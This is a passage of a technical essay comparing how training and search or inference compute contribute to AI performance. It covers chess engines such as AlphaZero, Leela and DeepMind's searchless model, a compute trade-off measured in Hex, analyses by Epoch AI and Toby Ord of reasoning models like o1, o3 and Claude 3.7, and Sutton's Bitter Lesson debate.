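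The largest model has 270 million parameters. To choose a move, it estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate, without looking further ahead. In fast games against people on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.3% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so memorization cannot explain its puzzle score.

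Against other programs on Lichess, the model's rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons. People there mostly play people, and programs mostly play programs, so the two sets of ratings may not be comparable. People also tend to resign lost games, while programs play on, and programs may punish the model's occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do.

The model can struggle to finish won games. When several moves all seem certain to win, its predictions don't favor the fastest, and it can switch between plans without making progress. Its input is only the current position, so it also cannot detect when it is about to repeat a position for the third time, which allows a draw. Ruoss and colleagues added a rule to avoid immediate repetitions. When the model rated its top five moves all above a 99% chance of winning, they used Stockfish to confirm this and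 choose among them. The 2895 rating therefore includes a little help from search at the end of won games.

Much of the model's knowledge also seems tied to ordinary chess. Its strength falls towards amateur level in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the starting back row, according to *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025). A search program needs only the rules to calculate in an unfamiliar position, although its evaluation may also become less accurate.

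The model plays "without search," but it was trained on estimates that took Stockfish the equivalent of 8,864 days of search on a single processor, or about 24 years. The model did not fully learn the results of those searches. In a tournament among programs, it had a rating of 2299, compared with 2711 for Stockfish with the same 50 milliseconds per move.

The same tournament included AlphaZero and an older Leela network, each with and without search:

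| | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Leela's value network, looking only one ply ahead, came within about 50 points of AlphaZero with a 400-simulation search. Better training had replaced nearly all the benefit of that search. But search still added 440 points to Leela's value network, so learning had not made search unnecessary.

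A network's design also affects how much it can store. Monroe and colleagues trained a Leela network that represents each square separately and adapts to how the pieces move. Without search, it had a rating of 2374, which was 75 points above DeepMind's largest model, and it needed about 56 times less computation per move. In the full Leela program, the new design added more than 100 points over an older network of similar size.

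Size alone is a less reliable guide to playing strength. *CHSM8* (2026) tested DeepMind's three models against a weakened Stockfish and rated the 136-million-parameter model at 2584 and the largest at 2505. In the original tournament, the largest model was slightly ahead.

### Look-ahead inside the network

A network that plays well without an external search might still look ahead internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela's policy network, which suggests moves from a single pass through its 15 layers. They chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker network did not. They looked for signs that Leela's network represented the player's following move, two plies after the move it had to choose.

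In one experiment, the researchers slightly changed a position and copied the network's internal values for a single square from the changed position into the original. When they chose the square where the later move would land, the network's confidence in the correct first move dropped sharply, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 13%. Copying the values for most other squares had much less effect. They also found a component that carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. A simple classifier trained to read the later move from the network's internal values was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% when the network had random settings.

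This is strong evidence of look-ahead in those puzzles, though Jenner and colleagues deliberately chose positions where it was likely. They also followed only one line of play, and search normally means comparing several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that the same network considers alternative lines. Cruz also found traces of moves as late as the seventh ply of a line, but these were weak and depended heavily on the type of position.

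A network that looks ahead internally may still not play the move it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela's network would have chosen after each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles where the right move appeared in a middle layer but later layers replaced it. The right move usually involved a sacrifice, and the replacement was usually a quiet move. When the researchers weakened the network's preference for safe play, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

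A newer Leela network can even miss checkmate in one move. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a position in which the network gave the mating move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. A search one ply deep would have found the mate, because the rules determine whether a move is checkmate. The network has to weigh the mate against everything else it has learned, in a fixed number of layers, whereas a tree search can continue for as long as there is time.

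### An exchange rate from Hex

If training can replace search, researchers should be able to measure how much of one substitutes for a given amount of the other. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Hex has simple rules, and its board can be made larger or smaller. An existing program also plays perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9, which gave Jones a fixed standard of comparison.

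Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, and saved 2,800 versions during training, when every search examined 64 positions. For the 9-by-9 board, Jones then varied the search during play from one position to 512 and measured the strength of each combination of network and search size. Jones could then find which combinations of training and search reached the same Elo rating.

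For each tenfold increase in training computation, a program could manage with about 15 times less computation during play. In a formula, for a fixed playing strength,

play computation ∝ (training computation)^(−1.18),

where 1.18 is the base-10 logarithm of 15. A program that needs 450 units of computation per move would need 30 after ten times as much training, and 2 after a hundred times as much. The exchange stops when the search is down to a single position, since the program still has to run its network once.

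Jones had expected computation during play to be needed in much smaller amounts than computation in training, and was surprised that the two traded at so close to an even rate. Jones's explanation is that a search has to improve play in only one position, while training has to improve it across all the positions that might arise.

Whether more training saves computation overall depends on how much the program will play. Let T be the computation spent on training and P the total spent on play. Training ten times as much adds 9T and saves 14/15 of P, so it reduces the total only if P is more than about 9.6 times T. A longer search usually uses less computation overall for a single match, but more training can use less if the program will play millions of games.

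The rate of 15 comes from one game on one size of board, with fairly small networks, so it may not hold for chess. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that other researchers found similar gains from training computation in Connect Four and Pentago, but this supports only the training half of the exchange. The comparison between Leela's value network and AlphaZero's search shows the same kind of substitution in chess, but it lacks the figures for training computation needed to calculate a rate.

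### Computation before the game

Positions per second, the usual measure of a chess program's search, leaves out training. In the 2018 match, AlphaZero examined a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish. It should therefore have been 726 points weaker, according to the trend line that Thompson and colleagues fitted to chess programs, but it was about 52 points stronger. Someone who counted only positions would credit the difference of nearly 780 points to AlphaZero's knowledge.

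That knowledge took a great deal of computation to produce. DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs for about nine hours to generate the training games, or about 45,000 chip-hours. In the match, AlphaZero's four TPUs had a little over three hours per game, or about 13 chip-hours. Training used as much chip time as roughly 3,500 match games, even without counting earlier experiments or the chips that adjusted the network. Training's share of AlphaZero's total chip time would fall from more than 99.9% if it played only one game to about 0.3% if it played a million.

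Older programs also used computation before play. Monroe and colleagues report that the Stockfish project uses thousands of processor cores to test more than 10,000 possible improvements a year. A fair comparison with AlphaZero would include the computation used in those tests, but it is unclear where such a count should stop. The 24 years of processor time behind DeepMind's searchless model do not include the work of developing Stockfish 16, which has a trained network of its own.

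Learned evaluation also makes experiments with old and new machines harder to interpret. No computer of 1995 could have produced the 100 billion positions that trained Stockfish 18's network, so part of that program's advantage on a 1995 machine would come from modern hardware. Hippke's tests largely avoided this problem because Stockfish 8 still had a handwritten evaluation function. For programs with learned evaluation, dividing the credit requires counting the computation used before play as well as during it.

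## How much of the gain of reasoning models comes from training, and how much from longer thinking?

Language models, like AlphaZero, use computation at two stages, first in training and then every time they are used. OpenAI's o1, which appeared in September 2024 as the first reasoning model, changed both. It was trained in a new way, and it wrote much more before answering. It did far better than its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, on tests of mathematics and science, and researchers have disagreed since then about which change was responsible.

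### How developers make and use a reasoning model

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. In pre-training, the developer adjusts the model until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. As Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe it, the developer gives the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems with known solutions or programming tasks with tests. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer. The checker returns a reward r, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training changes the model's parameters, θ, to raise the average reward,

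J(θ) = E[r(x, y)],

where x is a problem, y is the model's attempt at it, and E stands for the average over many problems and attempts.

Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice. Training makes the text of the two right attempts more likely and the text of the other six less likely, without anyone having to show the model how to reason. But if all eight attempts fail, there is no right attempt to reinforce, so the model learns little from that problem.

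This training tends to lengthen the chain of thought, even though the reward depends mainly on the answer. When DeepSeek used it while developing its R1 model, the average response grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 without anyone aiming for longer responses.

Users and developers can usually limit how much a trained model writes, with a token budget or a setting such as "low" or "high" effort. A model can use extra inference compute to write one longer chain of thought, or to make many separate attempts and pick an answer from them. The cost rises with the number of tokens in both cases.

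### o3 and the ARC-AGI puzzles

In December 2024, OpenAI let the ARC Prize Foundation test an early version of its next major reasoning model, o3. The foundation runs a benchmark called ARC-AGI. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that connects them and apply it to a new grid. Most people find the tasks easy, but GPT-3 had scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives o3's results at two levels of compute:

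| | Lower compute | Higher compute |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per task | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per task | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Score on 100 unpublished tasks | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Cost per task | $26 | $4,560 |
| Time per task | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

The costs are approximate, because ARC Prize recalculated them in 2025 from the price of a related model, o3-pro. At both levels, o3 used about 56,000 tokens per attempt, calculated by dividing the tokens by the attempts. The higher level let it make about 170 times as many attempts, not think longer in each one. The extra attempts reduced the share of tasks it failed from 24.3% to 12.5%.

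François Chollet, who created the benchmark and wrote the analysis, concluded that brute force could not explain the result. He wrote that "you couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results," and he took this as proof that progress depends on new ideas. He guessed that o3 searches through possible chains of thought, perhaps with a second model judging them, somewhat as AlphaZero searches through moves. OpenAI had not said how o3 worked, and Chollet called the details speculation.

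The jump from 5% to 75.7% is good evidence that something other than the number of attempts had changed, but weaker evidence about what it was. Even at the lower compute setting, o3 generated 335,000 tokens per task, so it had both new training and a lot of inference compute. OpenAI had also trained it on 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks, and ARC Prize had no version trained without those tasks to compare it with.

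The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). At high effort it returned answers for only 37 of the 100 tasks, too few for a score. This o3 was a different model from the preview and had less inference compute available. OpenAI had also tuned it for chat and had not trained it directly on the puzzles. Any of these differences could account for part of the drop from the preview's score.

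Programs have since come close to solving the whole benchmark. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports that the July 2026 version of DeepSeek V4 Flash scores 89.0% at $0.02 per task, slightly better than o3's best result at less than a two-hundred-thousandth of the price. Even at low effort it scores 84.0%. Scores have also risen sharply on ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor on which the released o3 stayed below 3%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on its private tasks in the competition results of December 4, 2026. The winning score was 91.25%, up from 24.03% the year before. Prices also reflect cheaper chips, smaller models and practice on similar puzzles, so they do not measure the saving in computation exactly, but a score that took 1,024 attempts in 2024 clearly no longer needs that many.

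### Epoch AI's estimate: a factor of ten, divided equally

In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI tried to put the gain from reasoning into a single number. They asked how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. Estimating this compute-equivalent gain took three steps:

- They took a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a benchmark score from pre-training compute.
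- They found the point on the curve that matches the reasoning model's score, and read off the compute there.
- They divided that figure by the compute that had gone into the ordinary model.

For o1 and GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the factor was about 9. Other pairs of models and two sets of math problems gave factors between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of around 10. Ho and Berg thought reasoning had probably helped more than the Transformer had, at least on these benchmarks. The extra training most likely added less than 20% to the compute for the ordinary model.

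One analysis divided the gain using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, which can run with or without "extended thinking". The analysis assumed that this model was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Under that assumption, the improvement from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 without extended thinking measures the effect of training, and the further improvement from turning on extended thinking measures the effect of longer thinking. The two contributed about equally. Because the factors multiply, each would account for a factor of about 3.2 in a tenfold gain.

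Ho and Berg listed several reasons for doubt. They fitted their curves to only a few models, some benchmark questions might have leaked into the training data, and Claude 3.7 may have included improvements other than reasoning training. The gain also varied with the task. Claude 3.7 with its largest thinking budget gained four times as much on a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, as on GPQA Diamond. About a tenth of the benchmarks they checked showed essentially no improvement from reasoning.

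Ho and Berg's most important caveat turned out to be that Claude 3.7 writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 even without extended thinking. The step they credited to training therefore also included some longer thinking.

### Ord's estimate: the same models at the same length

In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord used the same Epoch AI data to correct for this. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* plots each model's score against the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote. The different settings of Claude 3.7 lie close to a straight line, and Claude 3.5 lies a little below it. The vertical gap between Claude 3.5 and the line is the gain from training when answer length is held fixed. The rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

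| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Gain from more tokens | Share credited to longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Ord concluded that most of the gain came from longer thinking. On MATH level 5, the chains of thought were up to 30 times as long.

Much of the disagreement between Ord and Epoch AI comes from their different baselines. On MATH level 5, a thirtyfold increase in tokens added 28 points, or about 19 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, writing two to three times as many tokens adds 6 to 9 points. If those points are credited to training, as in Epoch AI's comparison, training accounts for 12 to 15 of the 34 points. Its share rises from 18% to roughly 35% to 44%, which is not far from half. Some of the remaining disagreement arises because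 Ord divided percentage points, while Epoch AI divided a factor of compute.

Ord's baseline isolates length better, but it depends on an extrapolation. Claude 3.5 wrote fewer tokens than Claude 3.7 at any setting, so the line has to be extended past its lowest measured point. Ord also admitted that a straight line cannot be right near 0% or 100%, where scores have to level off, which matters most for the mock AIME. Replacing the line with an S-shaped curve left the gain from training smaller than the gain from length.

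### The combination nobody measured

Both estimates count training first and longer thinking second. The opposite order would start with Claude 3.5 and let it write 30 times as much before adding any reasoning training. For MATH level 5, with Claude 3.5's own score as zero, the table looks like this:

| | Claude 3.5's usual length | About 30 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | not measured |
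| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +6 | +34 |

If the extra tokens would not have helped Claude 3.5, the missing entry is also 0, and training, counted second, gets all 34 points. If they would have added ten points, training gets 24, or 71%. Training's share on this benchmark could therefore be 18% or anything up to 100%, depending on the order and on the missing entry, which neither analysis includes. Averaging the two orders, as the Shapley value does, gives training 59% in the first case and 44% in the second.

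Ord wrote that reinforcement learning teaches a model to use long chains productively, but he still counted the gains from those chains under longer thinking, for an economic reason. A developer pays for training once but pays for every token of every answer. If most of the improvement appears only when the model writes 30 times as much, each answer costs about 30 times as much, however many answers the developer sells. Ord's 82% is therefore useful for setting prices, but it is misleading as a guide to whether the training was necessary, because a model without that training might have gained little or nothing from the same tokens.

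### What more reinforcement learning buys

The first reasoning models had very little reinforcement learning. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, published later the same month, Ord used two charts from OpenAI's announcement of o1 to estimate the effect of adding more. One shows the AIME score rising with training compute, and the other shows it rising with inference compute. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord could tell that both were logarithmic and covered a factor of about 100.

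Over that range, more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to about 80%, while more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord read the second slope as half the first. Going from 20% to 80% by training alone would then take four tenfold increases in compute instead of two, or 10,000 times as much compute instead of 100 times. In general, multiplying reinforcement learning compute by R would bring the same gain as multiplying inference compute by √R.

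Ord found some support in later models. On a chart for OpenAI's o3, four tenfold increases in training raised the score from about 26% to 88%. o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o1 needed roughly three times as many tokens to match o3's performance, which is consistent with a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

Gains from reinforcement learning were cheap while it was a tiny part of the total training cost. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning from o1 to o3 might have raised that total by only about 10%. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had already reached that point. Ord expected at most one more cheap step beyond GPT-5, after which progress would continue mainly through longer and more expensive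 answers.

Ord also estimated that an improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times more pre-training, would need a million times more reinforcement learning. He assumes that 100 times more pre-training is worth 1,000 times more inference compute, citing Jones and Epoch AI, and the million is the square of that 1,000. But Jones found that in Hex, each tenfold increase in training was worth 15 times more inference compute, so a hundredfold increase would be worth 225 times more. Squaring 225 gives about 50,000 instead of a million.

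In its reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), Epoch AI agrees that for tasks a model can already solve, longer thinking is often cheaper than more reinforcement learning. But it doubts the factor of 10,000, which rests on a few points read from charts without numbers. Small differences in those readings change the result considerably. Ord's rounded readings, a rise from 33% to 66% for a hundredfold increase, imply a factor of about 4,000, not 10,000, for the climb from 20% to 80%.

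Better training methods can also steepen the slope. Epoch AI cites a comparison, at a much smaller scale, in which performance rose more than twice as fast per tenfold increase in compute with a newer reinforcement learning method as with an older one. Doubling the slope in Ord's calculation would reduce the factor of 10,000 to 100, making training as efficient as longer thinking. OpenAI had little reason to economize on reinforcement learning when it trained o1 and o3, since this was still a small part of the cost.

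Longer chains of thought may explain some of the poor slope. If responses grow in proportion to the number of training steps, as they roughly did in DeepSeek's experiment, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps. A hundredfold increase in compute then allows only ten times as many steps. Part of the apparent weakness of reinforcement learning would come from the extra compute used to let the model think longer during training.

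Epoch AI also objects that the higher cost does not last. It estimates that the price of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At that rate, a thirtyfold increase would disappear in about 18 to 25 months. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million, at about a third of the cost. Developers can cut costs by training small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, and by training models to reason more briefly. Falling prices don't help anyone who always wants the newest capabilities, which was the case Ord had in mind. Epoch AI also warns that prices may seem to fall faster on benchmarks than in ordinary use, because small models trained by imitation do especially well on benchmarks.

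### New ability or likelier answers?

A harder test of training is whether it lets a model solve problems that the base model could never solve, or only makes it more likely to give answers that the base model already gave occasionally. In April 2025, Yue and colleagues tested this with a measure called pass@k. The model attempts each problem k times, and the problem counts as solved if at least one attempt is right. If the chance of success on each attempt is p,

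pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. In an invented example, a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 80% of the time and never solves the second. Its pass@1 has risen from 2% to 40%, but its pass@256 has fallen from over 99% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions of the same models trained by reinforcement learning, on math, programming and visual problems. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then passed them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one math benchmark, the largest base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. The base models also already gave a reasonable probability to the trained models' typical solutions.

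Lucky guesses could have produced such a result in mathematics, where wrong reasoning sometimes gives the right answer. To check, the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems from a set of grade-school questions, and the trained model had one for 23. The same pattern appeared in programming, where passing all the tests by luck is almost impossible.

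This matters for the missing entry in the Claude table. If a program can check every answer, a developer can replace some training with hundreds of attempts by the base model. Without such a checker, someone still has to pick the one right answer out of 128, and pass@k is designed to leave out that difficulty. Yue and colleagues used pass@k to find the limits of what a model can do, not to measure its usefulness. Much of what training provides in their experiments is the ability to give the right answer on the first attempt.

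They also found that training on a stronger model's solutions (distillation) extends the range of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) builds on that difference. The method uses repeated attempts to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning to consolidate what it learned. Both pass@1 and pass@256 improved with base models from three families. This counters the broad claim that training with reinforcement learning cannot go beyond the base model. It does not refute the narrower finding, because the new solutions may have come from the teacher rather than the model's own trial and error.

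Yue and colleagues tested small models and suggested that reinforcement learning on a larger scale might produce new abilities. Epoch AI thinks it already has. In its reply to Ord, it cites long software and research tasks that earlier models could not complete with any amount of inference compute. But it agrees with Ord that training makes these tasks possible largely by letting the model work productively for longer.

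### Reach, reliability and efficiency

If a newer model differed from an older one only in needing fewer tokens, the older one could always catch up by thinking longer. The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether this is so. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave three successive models each from Anthropic and OpenAI budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt on five benchmarks, and added earlier results on cybersecurity tasks. They divided the improvement between generations into three parts:

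- Reach is the proportion of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate attempts.
- Efficiency is the number of tokens it needs for the tasks within its reach.
- Reliability is how often it solves those tasks when it tries them again.

Reach improved on all six benchmarks in this analysis, reliability on five, and efficiency on four. McFadyen and colleagues considered efficiency the least consistent of the three. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, mostly stopped improving at smaller token budgets than their successors, which generally kept gaining. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that better training is equivalent to multiplying the token budget by a fixed amount. If an older model's score has leveled off, no practical number of extra tokens will raise it to the newer model's level. But the FrontierMath test used only 12 problems. New generations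 also bring changes in pre-training and data as well as more reinforcement learning, so the result does not show which part of the training extended their reach.

The value of longer thinking also varied widely between benchmarks. Raising the budget from a typical 1 million tokens to 10 million added 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, averaged over the models. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, going from 16 million to 30 million added 0.3 points. On HealthBench, which tests medical advice, going from 16,000 to 10 million also added 0.3 points. In an analysis like Ord's, longer thinking would account for a large share of the progress on FrontierMath and almost none on HealthBench.

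These scores favor long budgets because models could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, and on most benchmarks a single correct submission was enough. In half of the main runs, models also received feedback on whether each submission was right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in the runs without this feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) gave four open models budgets of only 64 to 4,096 tokens and found that the best model changed with the budget. On grade-school math problems, LLaMA-3.3 70B led at 256 tokens with 62.4%, ahead of GPT-OSS 20B with 48.6%, but GPT-OSS led at 4,096 tokens with 94.9%. On GPQA Diamond, an 8-billion-parameter model led at 512 tokens and a 70-billion-parameter model led at 1,024.

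Some of these reversals occur because a reasoning model runs out of tokens before it gives an answer. At 4,096 tokens, Qwen-3 32B had not finished 59.7% of the GPQA questions, and unfinished answers counted as wrong. On competition math problems at that budget, GPT-OSS led overall, but Qwen led on the problems that all four models had finished. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one at the same small token budget can therefore understate the gain from training, because the reasoning model was not trained to work within that limit. Ord's comparison is less affected by this problem, since the shortest answers it used were ones that Claude 3.7 had finished on its own.

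Giving a model more tokens sometimes made its answers worse. Even after Guedes de Souza and Panisson removed unfinished answers, the 8-billion-parameter model answered 19.1% of the GPQA questions correctly at one token budget but incorrectly at a larger one. Different models usually did this on different questions.

### Current models with less thinking, or none

Disabling a current model's thinking does not always stop it from reasoning in writing, which makes it hard to measure how much of its ability remains without long chains of thought. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found that Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, scored only slightly lower on FrontierMath with thinking disabled. But the model used its Python tool as a notepad, writing long comments in the code, printing something trivial and starting again. The small drop is therefore weak evidence of how the model would do without a chain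 of thought.

Epoch AI also notes that models have become much better at solving problems without writing out intermediate steps. This trend does not seem to come from reinforcement learning, and it may require larger models. If it continues, models will directly solve more of the problems that used to need a long chain of reasoning. Better networks had a similar effect in chess, where they let programs play well with shallower searches.

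Changing a model's effort setting is less drastic than switching its reasoning off, but it gives cleaner results. Between low and maximum effort, DeepSeek V4 Flash gains 5 points on ARC-AGI-1, from 84.0% to 89.0%, and 15 points on ARC-AGI-2, from 46.0% to 61.4%. Longer thinking adds less where short thinking already solves most of the tasks, so it will get less credit on any benchmark that models have nearly solved.

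The software around the model can matter more than either training or longer thinking. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports one model's September 2026 results with two kinds of supporting software. The standard software carries forward only the notes that the model selects. The other, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

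| Reasoning effort | Standard software | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the standard software, going from medium to maximum effort adds 24 points. With the adapter it adds almost nothing, because the score is already close to 100%. More effort also made the test cheaper, since the model needed fewer actions to finish each game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score tripled when the company turned on the same two features without retraining it. If the model's name or effort setting had also changed, a reader comparing the two published scores would have credited the whole improvement to training or to thinking time.

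### An outside estimate of progress in algorithms

Developers can run comparisons that outsiders cannot, but they publish few of them. One outside estimate of how fast algorithms are improving comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who put 179 models on a single scale of capability using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as

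C = k log F + b,

where k is the value of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. From three families of Meta's LLaMA models they estimated k at 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed level of capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

The same scale gives a rough check on the tenfold compute-equivalent gain. GPT-4o scores 1.77 for capability and o1 at high effort scores 2.28, a difference that would take about 21 times more training compute to produce. The difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest thinking budget would take only about 4 times more. Both factors are well within Epoch AI's range, though much of the underlying data is the same.

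Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year in total. If algorithms contributed 0.3 units of that, their share was a little over half. But k is so uncertain that the annual improvement in algorithms could be anywhere from 1 to 50 times, and the gain at fixed compute from 0.1 to 0.5 units. The share from algorithms could therefore be between about 18% and 91%.

The equation also has no term for inference compute. Every model that advanced the frontier on this scale between October 2024 and late 2025 was a reasoning model, and several of the scores come from high-effort settings. Any gain those models made by writing 30 times as many tokens is included in b, and so is attributed to better algorithms. Ord would attribute most of that gain to more computation.

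## Where does the comparison between chess and reasoning models hold, and where does it fail?

The best-known general lesson from chess and Go comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) argued that general methods that can use growing amounts of computation "ultimately" beat the alternatives by a wide margin.

### Sutton's argument

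Sutton's argument starts from the falling cost of computation. Researchers usually work as if they will never have a faster computer. On a fixed machine, building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program, and it helps for a while. But soon after a typical project ends, far more computation is available, and programs that can use it pull ahead. Sutton thinks knowledge and computation compete in practice, though they need not. Researchers have limited time and become attached to one approach, and built-in knowledge complicates a program in ways that make it harder to scale up. Sutton believes search and learning are the two kinds of method that can use almost any amount of computation.

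In Sutton's account, massive, deep search beat Kasparov, to the dismay of most computer-chess researchers, who had tried to use human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into avoiding search by using human knowledge, and that work proved irrelevant or worse once programs searched effectively at scale. Learning from self-play also mattered in Go, and Sutton groups it with search because both use large amounts of computation. He finds the same history in speech recognition and computer vision.

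This account fits Go better than chess. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and beat the version that had started with them. But Deep Blue used about 8,000 evaluation features, and its team spent most of the year before the 1997 match on chess knowledge. The writer Michael Nielsen therefore calls it a hybrid of massive search and expert knowledge. Most chess programmers also hadn't been resisting search. Selective programs were already rare by 1980, so the dismayed researchers must mostly have been people outside competitive computer chess.

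Nielsen also objects that "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred. He guesses that AlphaZero's method would have lost badly to Deep Blue if someone had tried it in 1997. That seems likely, since DeepMind needed 5,000 specialized chips to generate AlphaZero's training games. Even if Sutton is right about the long run, a team with a ten-year plan might do best with a hybrid.

### Human knowledge in the method

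In *A Better Lesson*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week that human ingenuity had only moved to designing a network's architecture, choosing how to train it and assembling its training data. For example, image-recognition networks can recognize an object anywhere in a picture because their designers built that ability in. Learning it from examples would take far more computation. Brooks also thinks labeling millions of images builds in knowledge just as much as writing a rule does.

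Sutton had partly allowed for this when he wrote that modern vision networks keep convolution, the design Brooks describes, and a few related assumptions, but discard older hand-built features. They mainly disagree about what to count. Sutton counts the facts about the subject that programmers put in, while Brooks wants to count the total cost of a solution, including human work, electricity and special chips.

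AI researcher Shimon Whiteson made a related reply in 2019, which he called the "Sweet Lesson". He argued, according to Li's blog post, that many of the methods that scale well, including self-play and reinforcement learning itself, are human inventions. Sutton later accepted this, saying in a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, that AI needs "fancy algorithms", as long as they scale with computation.

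*The Bitter Lesson* gives little support to anyone who wants to credit hardware instead of software, because a general method that makes good use of a large computer is itself software. AlphaGo Zero contained almost no built-in knowledge of Go, but two changes to its network design each added about 600 Elo points. Sutton could credit those gains to general methods, Brooks to human ingenuity, and Hyatt or Dailey to software.

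### Language models as example and counterexample

Sutton does not support larger language models, though their supporters often cite his essay. In a September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether language models were a case of the bitter lesson. Sutton answered that they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of a method that relied on human knowledge and lost.

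By 2026 Sutton was calling language models both a positive and a negative example. They can absorb the whole internet, which let developers use far more computation than before, but the internet is finite. He told Sequoia Capital that trying to get around this limit by generating artificial training data is "a big mistake", because the real world is much more complex than any simulation. His cofounder Khurram Javed added that people still have to decide which artificial data is good. In a lecture at MIT that May, Sutton said we would have to see whether another approach replaces language models, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026).

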